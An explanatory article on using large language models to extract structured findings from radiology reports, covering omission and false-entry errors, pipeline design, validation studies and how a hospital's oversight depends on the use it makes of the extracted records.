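# Safety and oversight of language-model extraction of findings from radiology reports

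## Radiology reports, structured data and what depends on them

A radiology report describes the findings of a medical imaging examination, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting these images, writes it for the doctor who ordered the examination. Most reports are ordinary prose, which suits someone reading about one patient but is little help to a hospital that wants to know which of its patients have a lung nodule, or how many head scans showed a bleed last year. Large language models (LLMs), the type of software behind ChatGPT, can turn the prose into data for these purposes, and hospitals have begun to use them this way.

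The models' most troublesome mistake is leaving out a finding that the radiologist reported, because someone who works only from the extracted data has no reason to check the report.

### The report

A typical report has four main parts. The indication gives the reason for the examination, often as a question. The comparison section lists earlier scans that the radiologist compared with the new one. In the findings section, the radiologist describes what the images show, usually organ by organ. In the impression, the radiologist summarizes the most important findings, answers any question in the indication and may recommend a next step, such as a repeat CT in six months.

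Professional bodies broadly agree on this content, but they agree less about how much a radiologist should write when nothing is wrong. Only three of the six guidelines compared in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* recommend reporting normal findings. The cancer imaging template in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* leaves clearly benign incidental findings (harmless things unrelated to the reason for the scan) to the radiologist's discretion. If a report doesn't mention the kidneys, they may have been normal, or the radiologist may have seen a simple cyst and thought it not worth reporting, and no extraction method can determine which.

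In teaching hospitals, a junior doctor often drafts the report. At one hospital in Kunming, China, which supplied the reports for *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, radiologists with one to seven years of experience write the drafts, and colleagues with at least eight years review them. The report becomes final when the responsible radiologist signs it. It is then both "a communication tool and a legal document", according to the *SNMMI Procedure Standard/EANM Practice Guideline on Pediatric 18F-FDG PET/CT for Oncology 1.0*, a joint guideline of American and European nuclear-medicine societies.

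Radiologists could in principle fill in a form instead. Their societies have recommended structured reporting for more than a decade, and the doctors who receive the reports seem to want it. In a survey described in *Radiology report: what is the opinion of the referring physician?*, 67.1% preferred structured reports and 17.1% preferred free text. But the burden falls on radiologists, and adoption has been slow. Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, attribute this to longer reporting times, disagreement about templates and disruption to dictation. *Structured reporting: a fusion reactor hungry for fuel* also points to habit. It traces the narrative form back more than a century and says radiologists keep to it mainly because their teachers trained them that way. Radiologists will probably keep writing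 free text for a good while.

### Structured extraction

In structured extraction, radiologists write reports as usual, and software then uses the finished text to fill in a schema, a list of fields and the values each field may take. For example, from a sentence about a new 8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, it might enter "nodule" under finding, "8 mm" under size, "right upper lobe" under location and "new" under change. The resulting record accompanies the signed report, which stays unchanged.

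In radiology, LLMs also interpret images, draft reports and check drafts for errors, and these tasks are easy to confuse with extracting findings from reports. Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, sorted 67 studies from 2022 to 2024 by task and listed ten under extraction, eleven under diagnosis from images, fourteen under generating reports and one under detecting errors.

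Results for one task do not carry over to another. Diagnostic performance in those studies ranged from 16% to 86%, which does not show whether a model can copy a measurement from a paragraph. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, report a failure at proofreading, which is also a different skill from extraction. Extraction treats the report as correct, so if the radiologist missed a tumour, even a flawless extraction will omit it.

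### Omissions and false entries

An extracted record can have two kinds of error. An omission is a finding in the report that is missing from the record, and a false entry is a value in the record that the report does not support.

A research project at University Hospital Basel provides real numbers for both. Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026), in *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, wanted reference values for the size of the brain's fluid-filled chambers and used a language model to weed out head scans whose reports mentioned disease. To test the model, a doctor read 471 randomly selected reports without seeing its answers. These are the results for space-occupying lesions, meaning tumours and other masses:

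| | Lesion in the report | No lesion in the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recorded a lesion** | 18 | 11 (false entries) |
| **Model recorded no lesion** | 4 (omissions) | 438 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of findings in the reports that the system extracts (18 of 22, or 82%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of extracted findings that are correct (18 of 29, or 62%). Negative predictive value is the share of "absent" results that are correct (438 of 442, or 99.1%).

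Overall accuracy was 96.8%, but a program that always answered "no lesion" would have scored 95.3% on the same reports. Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that the four omissions amount to only 0.85% of the reports they checked, but that figure is small largely because lesions were rare. If half the reports had contained a lesion, the same model with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would have had a negative predictive value of about 84%. For anyone worried about missed findings, sensitivity is the first number to check, and here it is based on just 22 lesions.

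### From rules to prompts

Radiologists spend much of a report ruling things out, so a simple search for "pneumothorax" (air around the lung that can make it collapse) brings up many patients who do not have one. Early software handled this with negation rules. NegEx, published by Chapman and colleagues in 2001, looks for phrases such as "no evidence of" and marks nearby medical terms as absent. Rule-based labellers for chest X-rays extended the idea. The CheXpert labeller, from a Stanford group in 2019, uses lists of phrases to find mentions of 14 observations and classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Anyone can inspect such rules, but someone has to write them, and radiologists keep using new phrasings. *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction*, a pilot study on mammography reports, reports that classical methods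 did well with names and dates but poorly with more complex descriptions.

The next generation of labellers learned from examples. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word using the words around it. Researchers add a small classifier that learns from reports labelled by hand. In 2020 Smit, Jain and colleagues built a BERT labeller for radiology reports using both the output of automatic labellers and expert annotations.

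For *A scoping review of large language model based approaches for information extraction*, Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke (2024) searched five databases on 1 August 2023 and found 34 eligible studies. Twenty-seven used BERT or a model derived from it, one used a similar model and six used older neural networks. None used a generative model, the kind that writes its answer as new text. All 34 needed a fixed list of things to extract and labelled reports to learn from. Reichenpfader and colleagues saw one safety advantage in the BERT design. Because such a model feeds a simple classifier and composes no text, it cannot make up content the way a generative model can.

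Since then generative models have taken over much of the research. GPT-4 was the most common model in the 67 studies that Al Zaabi and colleagues reviewed, and *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* later counted 246 LLM studies in radiology, 93 of them on reporting. The appeal is mostly convenience. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that turning reports into labels used to require training a custom model for each use, whereas now a written instruction, the prompt, is enough.

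It is less clear whether accuracy also improved. In one early comparison that Reichenpfader and colleagues cite, ChatGPT scored 0.88 on a measure combining sensitivity and precision, behind a BERT-based method at 0.91 and a set of rules at 0.93. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information*, pooled 28 studies published up to November 2024 and found a sensitivity of 90% for language models and 88% for older methods, with no significant difference in overall performance. But they counted BERT as a language model, and they used only the best model from each study, which raises the results for both groups. All this evidence predates the current models, so it is weak evidence of how accurate they are.

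The bigger change is that extraction can now run on a whole archive without human oversight. Puttkammer and colleagues did this with the reports of a Munich university hospital, using an open-weight model (one that a hospital can download and run on its own machines). The system produced structured output for 96.5% of 2.19 million reports, a job that would take about 70 days on a single graphics processor. That percentage measures how often the system returned output, not whether the output was correct. In a separate sample of 920 reports used to assess quality, junior radiologists left 88.7% of the fields unchanged.

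A senior radiologist then classified the main error in the 100 lowest-scoring reports of that sample. It was incomplete transcription in 63 and invented content in four. Puttkammer and colleagues regard omission as the easier failure to deal with, because a missing statement shows up as an empty or placeholder field. This seems too optimistic, because their system enters "not mentioned" wherever it finds no information, whether the radiologist never raised the subject or the model dropped it. A person can tell which happened by checking the report, but not by running a query over two million records.

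### What an error costs

How much this matters depends on what the hospital does with the records.

Extraction errors do relatively little harm when the findings are used to select a research cohort. The Basel group began with 42,211 head scans and ended with 2,608, and nobody's treatment depended on the selection. The model found no lesion in 8,943 of the reports it screened. If the omission rate in the test sample held for all of these, about 80 did describe a lesion, although other criteria would have excluded some of them. A few unsuitable scans among thousands barely change a percentile curve, provided the omissions are not concentrated in one kind of patient.

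Registries (standing databases of patients with a given condition) and measures of hospital quality also use data extracted from reports. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), a study of 947 Dutch reports from a dementia clinic, names registry building as its main purpose. These uses are not urgent, so there is time to check the data. But an error can stay in a registry for years and distort every analysis that draws on it, including comparisons that managers act on.

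Some hospitals also monitor AI that reads images by comparing its results with the extracted findings. If the extraction omits a finding that the imaging AI correctly detected, the detection looks like a false alarm. A single error does little harm, but a pattern of errors could hide a product's failures or make a good product look unreliable.

An error in a follow-up worklist affects an individual patient. These worklists identify people whose reports call for another scan or a referral, and a patient missing from the list may not be contacted. Urgent alerts, for findings that must reach a clinician within minutes or hours, leave the least time to notice a mistake. Both uses are older than generative models. The studies that Yang and colleagues pooled include a web application for tracking incidental adrenal masses, a classifier for reports that require follow-up imaging, and a system that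 helps radiologists pick out urgent cases for prompt communication.

### Safety net or only channel

This ranking assumes that people act on the record, but often they don't. Hospitals have other ways to communicate important findings. Under the nuclear-medicine guideline, the reporting doctor should speak to the referring physician about an important finding before the written report is complete, and document the time and the name of whoever took the message. NORCAL Group, a liability insurer, gives a similar summary of guidance from the American College of Radiology (ACR), in which routine reports go through the usual channels but findings such as a pneumothorax or a badly misplaced tube call for faster contact. ACR's *Communication* (2019) also requires facilities seeking accreditation to have a delivery system that reasonably ensures receipt and a policy for non-routine findings.

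An extraction tool that a hospital adds to its existing procedures is a backup. If it misses a finding, the phone call still happens. If the hospital drops the call and relies on the alert alone, nobody is told about the findings the tool misses.

Suppose a hospital has 100 critical findings in a year and its phone calls fail for five of them. A tool with 82% sensitivity, the Basel figure for lesions, would miss about one of those five if it backed up the calls, but about 18 of the 100 if it replaced them. The estimate for the backup is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the tool's failures are unrelated to the people's, and both may well miss a finding in the middle of a long paragraph.

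The oversight a use needs depends on whether extraction is a safety net or the only channel at least as much as on the use's place in the ranking. When it is a safety net, the main jobs are to keep false alarms few enough that staff go on reading the alerts, and to make sure that the phone calls continue. When it is the only channel, somebody has to examine the records in which the model found nothing, since that is where the omissions are. Registries are nearly always the only channel for the people who query them, but periodic sampling is enough because the stakes per error are low. The stakes are higher for an urgent alert with no phone call behind it, so periodic sampling is not enough there.

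A tool can also change from one role to the other without anyone deciding that it should. A follow-up worklist might start as a backstop for referring doctors who forget a recommendation. If the list works well for a year, some of those doctors may stop reading the recommendations because they reasonably assume the coordinator will arrange the follow-up. The software and its sensitivity haven't changed, but the list is now the only channel for those doctors' patients, and it needs the checks appropriate to that role.

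## How a language model turns a report into a record, and where it errs

An extraction system runs a language model between fairly ordinary software steps, and a finding can go missing at any step. This invented chest CT report contains several features that cause problems in practice.

> Chest CT with contrast, 14 September 2026
>
> Indication: Cough and breathlessness.
>
> Comparison: Chest CT, 3 February 2026.
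>
> Findings: Previous CT: 5 cm consolidation in the left lower lobe. This has cleared. Mild emphysema in both upper lobes with some scarring, a 7 mm solid nodule in the right middle lobe and minor collapse at the lung bases. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax, pericardial effusion or enlarged lymph nodes. Breathing artefact blurs the smaller arteries; cannot exclude a small pulmonary embolism. Ascending aorta 4.2 × 3.8 cm. Surgical clips in the right armpit.
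>
> Impression: 1. Small right pleural effusion. 2. Left lower lobe pneumonia has cleared. 3. Small pulmonary embolism not excluded.

Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid, usually from pneumonia. A pleural effusion is fluid around a lung, and a pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in a lung artery. The nodule may be an early cancer, but the radiologist mentioned it only once, in the middle of a sentence about emphysema, and left it out of the impression.

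### From the archive to the prompt

The software first copies the finished report from the hospital's archive, which also holds many entries that aren't reports. Puttkammer and colleagues started with 2,284,452 rows and removed 47,807 without a valid identifier and 49,663 headers for scans imported from other institutions. A hospital needs to keep a list of the reports for which the system returns no output, because later searches won't find them. It also needs to fetch reports again when radiologists amend them, since an addendum may contain the most important finding.

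Some pipelines then cut the report into sections. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, a small model removes everything outside the findings and impression and merges in any addenda before a larger model checks the result for errors. An extraction pipeline can do the same, which leaves less text that could cause errors in the main model's output. But careless cutting omits findings before extraction begins. For example, keeping only the impression of the invented report would remove the nodule.

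Retrieval, a more aggressive approach, gives the model only the passage that looks most relevant to the question. Jabal, Warman and colleagues tested it at Duke University in *Language Models and Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Structured Data Extraction* (2024). Retrieval raised accuracy by 48 percentage points on pathology reports, which averaged about 2,500 words. On brain MRI reports, which averaged 265 words, accuracy fell by about eight points, but the results varied too much between models for the drop to be statistically significant. Most radiology reports are short enough for the model to read whole, so there is little reason to risk lower accuracy by using retrieval.

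Suppose the schema for the invented report has eight fields, including lung nodules, pulmonary embolism and adrenal masses (the adrenal glands sit above the kidneys and often appear at the bottom of a chest CT). Each finding can be "present", "absent", "uncertain" or "not mentioned". The last two values are needed because, if the schema offered only "yes" and "no", the model would have to choose one of them for the embolism that the radiologist couldn't exclude and for the adrenal glands, which the radiologist never discussed.

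A finding that has no field cannot enter the record unless the designers include a catch-all field. This becomes a serious problem when one system handles many kinds of examination and has to select the schema itself. Puttkammer and colleagues gave their system 150 templates, and it selected an appropriate set for 87.7% of reports on a single body region but only 54.1% of reports on several.

The prompt then contains the report, the list of fields and a definition of each. The definitions should specify, for example, which of two aortic measurements to record. Jabal and colleagues found that detailed instructions raised accuracy on radiology reports by 12 points on average compared with a one-sentence prompt, and that worked examples raised it by 32, though results differed widely between models. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

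The choice of examples also matters. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on counts of infarcts (areas of dead brain tissue). Accuracy was 66% without examples and 81% when the prompt included three similarly worded reports with their correct answers. Across all the variables, randomly chosen examples gave no significant improvement.

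### What a fixed format guarantees

The model writes its answer in JSON, a text format that other software can read. A correct entry for the nodule might look like this:

```
"lung_nodule": {
  "status": "present",
  "size_mm": 7,
  "location": "right middle lobe",
  "evidence": "a 7 mm solid nodule in the right middle lobe"
}
```

Models do not always follow this format when the prompt asks for it. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a study of doctors' notes, reports that many models produced broken JSON or added conversational remarks even when given a rigid schema. Developers therefore enforce the format as the model writes. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In constrained decoding, the software blocks every piece that would violate the schema,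 and the model continues with one of the rest. The status field can then contain only one of its four permitted values.

Constraints on a model's output format vary in strength. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more reliable but did not guarantee that it would match a particular schema, according to the company's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The newer feature is meant to produce valid JSON that also matches the schema. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Structured Outputs*, promises that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside the permitted list.

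Models occasionally fail to produce valid output even when the format is enforced. In *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026), a study of cardiac MRI reports, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B sometimes kept reasoning until it ran out of space and never produced a valid answer. When output is invalid, the pipeline in *RadPRISM* (2026) sends the model a correction, increases its reasoning effort and tries again, up to a set limit.

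But format enforcement only guarantees a permitted value, so the model can still wrongly enter "not mentioned" for the nodule. All the structured reports that Puttkammer and colleagues produced were valid JSON, but the junior radiologists still found fields to correct. Small error rates per field also add up over a long record. In the cardiac study, with the schema enforced, GPT-OSS-20B got 96.07% of individual values right, but got every value right in only 49.09% of reports.

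Enforcing an output format may also affect accuracy, though Jabal and colleagues found no significant effect. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, requests for formatted output significantly reduced the performance of a Llama model and a related DeepSeek model in almost every task, while o1-mini and GPT-5-mini did equally well with or without them. It makes sense to test a model with the format the hospital will use.

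### Units, quotations and automatic checks

After the model answers, conventional software standardizes the values. It converts the aorta's 4.2 cm to 42 mm, and maps "embolus", "PE" and "clot in the pulmonary artery" to a single term. This is mostly harmless, but missing values need care. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026), a study of endometriosis ultrasound reports, treated 0 and "NA" as equivalent when scoring certain fields. This suited the study's protocol, but in a registry it would make a count of zero indistinguishable from a missing count.

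A software failure can also look like a clinical answer. The code for the brain MRI study entered "missing" whenever the model's output was not valid JSON. All the output was valid, so this did no harm. But when the prompt had no examples, the model returned an empty record for an average of 13 of the roughly 474 reports in each test. It had instructions to do this if the text was not a valid radiology report, but every text was one. A live system should give such cases their own code so that someone investigates them.

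Many designs also require the model to quote the report for each value, as in the nodule entry above. The software can then check that the quoted words occur in the report, and a person can compare them with the value without reading the whole report. For this reason, the interface that Li and colleagues describe links each field to the relevant place in the original document.

Quotations are a good way to expose invented content. They can also help check an entry of "absent" if the rules require the model to quote the radiologist's words ruling out the finding. The report has no such words about the adrenal glands, so the software could reject "absent" and enter "not mentioned". An omitted nodule is much harder to catch because an empty field has no quotation to check. The software can search the report for the word "nodule" whenever that field is empty, but this only works for findings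 with predictable names.

The final checks test for impossible values and contradictions, such as an aorta 4.2 mm wide or a size for a nodule that the record marks as absent. They won't detect an aorta recorded as 38 mm instead of 42 mm, because both widths are plausible.

### Local and cloud models

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers or send its reports to a commercial model in the cloud. The main argument for running it locally is privacy, since reports contain sensitive patient data. Sending them to a company usually requires a contract and sometimes isn't possible. The brain MRI study includes no comparison with commercial models because its researchers could not send the reports to outside servers.

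Removing names and other identifiers first is a compromise. The Kunming researchers did this for *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* and kept the file linking the reports to patients on a restricted internal system. A hospital that wants to act on the records would need a similar file to identify which patient has the nodule.

Local models also make version control easier. The model stays the same until the hospital replaces it, so if accuracy changes, staff can look for the cause in the reports or in their own software. With a cloud model, the provider controls the servers and may withdraw a version that the hospital has validated. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues used a dated release of GPT-4.1 at its least random setting but could not completely rule out small variations caused by the provider's servers. A new prompt or a different program for running the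 model may also alter a local system's results, so the hospital should record these along with the model's version.

The disadvantage is that hardware limits the size of the model. Li and colleagues ran models of up to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, whose count is a rough measure of its size) on a personal computer with one graphics card, but larger models generally need data-centre equipment. Larger models also tend to be better. In the brain MRI study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched or beat the 8-billion version on nearly every variable.

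Local processing can still be cheaper for very large jobs. Puttkammer and colleagues estimate that sending their archive to a commercial service would have cost about $48,000 at mid-range prices and $120,000 for a top model. They also cite three studies in which open-weight and proprietary models were similarly accurate on radiology text, so protecting privacy may not reduce accuracy much.

### A correct record and a faulty one

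Here is what the pipeline should produce from the invented report, next to a plausible failure.

| Field | What the radiologist wrote | Correct record | Faulty record | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | "a 7 mm solid nodule in the right middle lobe" | Present, 7 mm, right middle lobe | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | "No pneumothorax, pericardial effusion or enlarged lymph nodes" | Absent | Present | Negation |
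| Pulmonary embolism | "cannot exclude a small pulmonary embolism" | Uncertain | Absent | Uncertainty |
| Consolidation | "Previous CT: 5 cm consolidation… This has cleared" | Absent | Present, 5 cm | Time |
| Side of pleural effusion | Left in the findings, right in the impression | Conflict | Right | Side |
| Largest width of ascending aorta | "4.2 × 3.8 cm" | 42 mm | 38 mm | Measurement |
| Previous breast cancer surgery | "Surgical clips in the right armpit" | Not mentioned | Present | Unwarranted inference |
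| Adrenal mass | Nothing | Not mentioned | Absent | "Not mentioned" recorded as "absent" |

Every value in the faulty record is a permitted one, so it would pass a format check.

Omission and false entry describe what happened to the record, and most of the other error types describe how it happened. The entries for the lymph nodes, the old consolidation and the surgery are all false entries, for different reasons. The same misreading can also lead to either an omission or a false entry. Recording the possible embolism as "absent" hides a concern the doctor needs to know about, while recording it as "present" would add a diagnosis that nobody has made.

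Negation is an old problem that is still not fully solved. In the example, one "No" applies to three findings, and the lymph nodes are furthest from it. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* warns that language software still struggles with negated and speculative statements, and that clinicians lose trust in alerts when up to 40% of the highlighted terms are false positives.

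Hedged statements are difficult partly because schemas tend to require a single answer. When radiologists in the brain MRI study graded brain shrinkage as "1 to 2", the model usually recorded either 1 or 2. An "uncertain" value records the radiologist's doubt, which is different from the model's confidence in its answer.

The report can't settle which side the effusion is on, because the radiologist wrote both left and right. The record should show this conflict, but a model that gives priority to the impression will enter "right" with no sign of it.

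Models with a lot of medical knowledge may infer findings that the radiologist didn't report. For example, clips in the armpit are often a sign of breast cancer surgery, so a model may record the surgery when the report mentions only the clips. Llama 3.1 sometimes assigned a score for brain shrinkage that the radiologist had not given. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, a Llama model made 75 errors by assuming nonexistent values for SUVmax, a measure of tracer uptake on PET scans. This was the most frequent error by any model on any task in the study.

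Most misclassifications in the brain MRI study came from confusing "not mentioned" with "absent". When the researchers treated the two as equivalent, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the possible answers) rose by up to 14 percentage points for findings that radiologists often left out. This error probably matters little to someone compiling a list of patients with infarcts. It is more dangerous if a doctor takes "absent" to mean that a radiologist looked and found nothing.

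### Endometriosis reports

Li and colleagues compared three local models with a clinical research assistant at extracting findings from 49 endometriosis ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. In endometriosis, tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, and a detailed ultrasound report may describe many sites. The models and the assistant filled in a schema with 185 fields, and the researchers scored them against answers that an expert had checked.

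| | Mean accuracy | Approximate wrong fields per report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.02% | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.53% | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.89% | 39 |
| Research assistant | 98.40% | 3 |

A field counted as correct when both the model and the expert marked it "not mentioned". With 185 fields, there must have been many of these easy matches, so accuracy may have been lower on the findings that the reports did contain.

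The best model scored 97.3% on dates and 92.7% on numbers, but 80.0% on free text and 77.3% on fields with a fixed list of clinical options, which made up 157 of the fields. Weighting these scores by the number of fields gives about 78%, which doesn't match the overall score well. The researchers probably calculated the overall score differently, but the differences between field types are still informative. The model tended to leave out findings, mishandle negation or choose the wrong clinical term.

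The research assistant rarely misunderstood the medicine and made mostly clerical errors, such as reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not entering them in three separate fields. Software can catch many of these errors, but it cannot easily detect when a model enters a valid term for the wrong condition.

GPT-OSS-20B was also the least consistent of the models. On a few reports its accuracy fell below 65%, which means at least 65 wrong fields in each of those records. Some of these reports had unusual formatting, which set off a series of errors. Others contained many negated or conditional findings.

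The researchers then tried telling the model which seven fields were the most clinically important. Mean accuracy was 88.8% with this prompt and 87.0% with the general one, a small difference given that scores varied by more than six points from report to report. This is consistent with the large gains that Jabal and colleagues got from better prompts, because their prompts explained which answers were valid and gave examples. Telling a model that a field is important doesn't help it understand the field.

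The sample was small and came from one clinic, and all three models were small enough to run on a desktop computer. The results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do, but they are a reason for caution if a hospital plans to use a small model.

### Aortic aneurysm reports

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can be fatal if it bursts. Doctors rely largely on its width to decide whether to operate. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Extraction of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Features*, Mukherjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models on 500 CT reports from a New York health system, 204 of which described an aneurysm. Two medical students determined the correct answers from the report text, and a senior doctor settled disagreements. The ranges below cover the four models.

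| Field | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm present | 90.2–94.6% | 86.3–94.1% |
| Size | 66.7–88.2% | Not applicable |
| Previous aortic repair | 89.6–97.0% | 56.4–95.7% |
| Rupture | 94.1–98.5% | 28.6–57.1% |
| Signs of impending rupture | 90.7–91.7% | 18.2–59.1% |

The models were good at recognising an aneurysm, though even the best of them, GPT-OSS-20B, missed 12 of the 204.

The models had more trouble with size, sometimes giving an older measurement or choosing the wrong dimension. The prompt asked for the current transverse width, or the largest measurement if the radiologist had not specified one. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B took 7.6 cm from the section on blood vessels when the impression gave 8.5 cm. Llama3-Med42-8B, which has extra medical training, produced an average of 6.6 cm when the true average was 4.9 cm. Guidelines recommend surgery above 5.5 cm in men and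 5.0 cm in women, so errors this large could change a patient's treatment.

The two larger models found about 95% of cases of previous aneurysm repair, but Qwen2.5-7B found only 56%. GPT-OSS-20B also wrongly inferred that a patient had already had an aneurysm repaired from stents in the iliac arteries, which branch off below the aorta.

The models also recorded aneurysm shapes that the reports did not state. Radiologists described 52 aneurysms as fusiform (bulging evenly all round) and did not describe the shape of 138. GPT-OSS-20B recorded 88 as fusiform, so at least 36 of those entries had no support in the reports. Most aneurysms are fusiform, so the unsupported entries may often have been right about the aneurysm, but they were still false records of what the reports said.

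Rupture is the most worrying field. Only seven of the 204 aneurysms had ruptured, so a program that always answered "no" would have been 96.6% accurate. Three of the four models found four of the seven ruptures, and the other found two. All four missed the same three cases, so comparing the models' answers would not have revealed them. Seven cases are far too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but missing three ruptures that radiologists had explicitly reported is still a serious failure.

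The results for impending rupture are harder to interpret. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the missed cases to a conservative bias in the models. In one case, the aneurysm had grown to 8.5 cm and might have been leaking around a graft, but GPT-OSS-20B answered "no" because there were no classic signs of rupture. However, the students had a list of signs to look for, including a width above 7 cm and growth of 10 mm or more, while the prompt only asked the models whether there was "any evidence" of impending rupture. The missing definition may explain at least some of the failures, and repeating the test with the students' list in the prompt would help check this.

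### Errors already in the signed report

Faithful extraction also passes on the radiologist's mistakes. If the nodule is in the left lung but the radiologist wrote "right", the correct extraction is "right". Some of these errors are visible in the text, like the conflicting sides of the effusion, and a language model could look for them before extraction. Two studies from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how well this works.

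Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues took 256 radiology reports and made four versions of each, each with one deliberate error. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 altered reports and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 54.0%. When the error put a finding in the wrong place, for example by changing right to left, GPT-4.1 flagged it in 81.7% of CT reports but only 49.0% of MRI reports. It did worst with physical impossibilities such as "metal calcifications" in the brain, flagging 34% to 48% of them depending on the type of scan.

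*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* used 95,582 real reports from the Kunming hospital. Two senior radiologists found at least one error in 4.6% of them. Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. In a separate test on 300 of the faulty reports, Qwen3 identified and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists who also saw only the text.

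Much of the gap probably comes from differences in study design. The Kunming study counted only errors that a reader could identify from the text, including typing mistakes, wrong units and contradictions between the findings and the impression. The other study included errors that require medical knowledge to recognise. It also used English translations of German reports and a general prompt without examples, and it tested two older models without first selecting the better one. The Kunming researchers compared five models on 10,000 of their reports and continued with the one that performed best.

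Each study has a weakness that makes its headline figure less trustworthy. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues included no unaltered reports, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the false-alarm rate is unknown. In the Kunming study, the final test included the reports used to choose the model, which may have raised its score slightly. Surprisingly, the two senior radiologists agreed with each other less closely than the model agreed with their final verdict. But the model also achieved a balanced accuracy of 94% on 44,839 reports from a second hospital.

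The Kunming results on contradictions are the most relevant to extraction. Qwen3 detected 93% of the cases where the findings and impression disagreed, and a quarter of its flags for this type of error were wrong. That seems good enough to justify a check before extraction, provided the model doesn't try to resolve the conflict. If the two sections disagree about which side an effusion is on, for example, only someone who looks at the scan can say which is right. The radiologist can then issue an addendum, and the software has to fetch the amended report and extract it again.

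## Measuring how often findings are missed

To count omissions, a hospital needs a set of reports whose findings it already knows. People identify those findings by reading the reports, and their answers form the reference standard. An accuracy figure in an extraction study is a rate of agreement with those readers, so it matters who they were and how they worked.

### Making a reference standard

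In the usual method, two people read each report and fill in the same schema as the model, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Answers they agree on are kept, and a more senior doctor decides the rest, a step called adjudication.

The readers work from written rules, because many reports allow more than one reasonable answer. For example, readers could disagree about whether "cannot exclude a small pulmonary embolism" counts as an embolism, or whether a lung nodule the radiologist calls suspicious counts as a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from a cancer elsewhere). It matters more that both readers follow the same rules than which answers the rules give. The model needs the same rules in its prompt, or it will lose marks for not following conventions it wasn't given, as may have happened with impending rupture in the aneurysm study.

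The test also needs to include ambiguous reports. *Inferring cancer disease response from radiology reports using large language models* used independent readers, written guidelines and an adjudicator, but excluded reports that the readers could not classify with certainty. A live system has to process those reports too, and will probably do worse on them.

Reading every report twice takes a lot of work, so some researchers have people judge or correct the model's output instead. Builtjes and Hering (2026) did this in *Tracking Cancer Through Text*, with two readers and 50 pairs of Dutch reports. This method can undercount omissions, because any that the readers overlook become part of the reference standard and are scored as correct.

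*Digital Registrar*, a study of pathology reports, includes a partial check for this problem. Two pathologists corrected a model's drafts and later coded 196 of the cases again without a draft. Their agreement stayed the same in 72 of 93 comparisons, improved in 14 and worsened in 7. This is mildly reassuring, but two people can agree just as well when both miss what the draft left out. A more direct test would be to count the findings they recorded only without a draft.

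Software can reduce the number of fields people need to review if the reports come from a template. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) in Heidelberg used software to accept any field whose text exactly matched a permitted value. Two radiologists reviewed only the remaining 769 of about 41,000 fields. A random audit of 400 accepted fields found no software errors. Free-text reports rarely match permitted values exactly, so people still need to read them.

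*A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found 75 studies that gave no details of how people had labelled the reports. Only 56 studies reported how well the labellers agreed.

### When the readers disagree

Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when most answers are "absent". Before settling their differences, the two senior radiologists in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* agreed on whether there was an error in 97.9% of the Kunming reports. But their positive agreement was only 79.4%, so when one found an error, the other found one in the same report about four times out of five. The overall figure was higher because it also counted the many reports that both considered fine.

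Cohen's kappa is a common way to adjust for this. It subtracts the agreement that two readers would reach by chance, given how often each one gives each answer, and rescales the rest. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The studies in Casey and colleagues' review reported kappas from 0.43 to 1.

Even rare disagreements add up when a record has many fields. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, two readers agreed on 97.3% of the fields in a set of breast reports, but on every field in only 75.5% of the reports. If one reader's answers are used to judge correctness, a developer who promises fully correct records for 95% of such reports is promising closer agreement with that reader than the second reader achieved.

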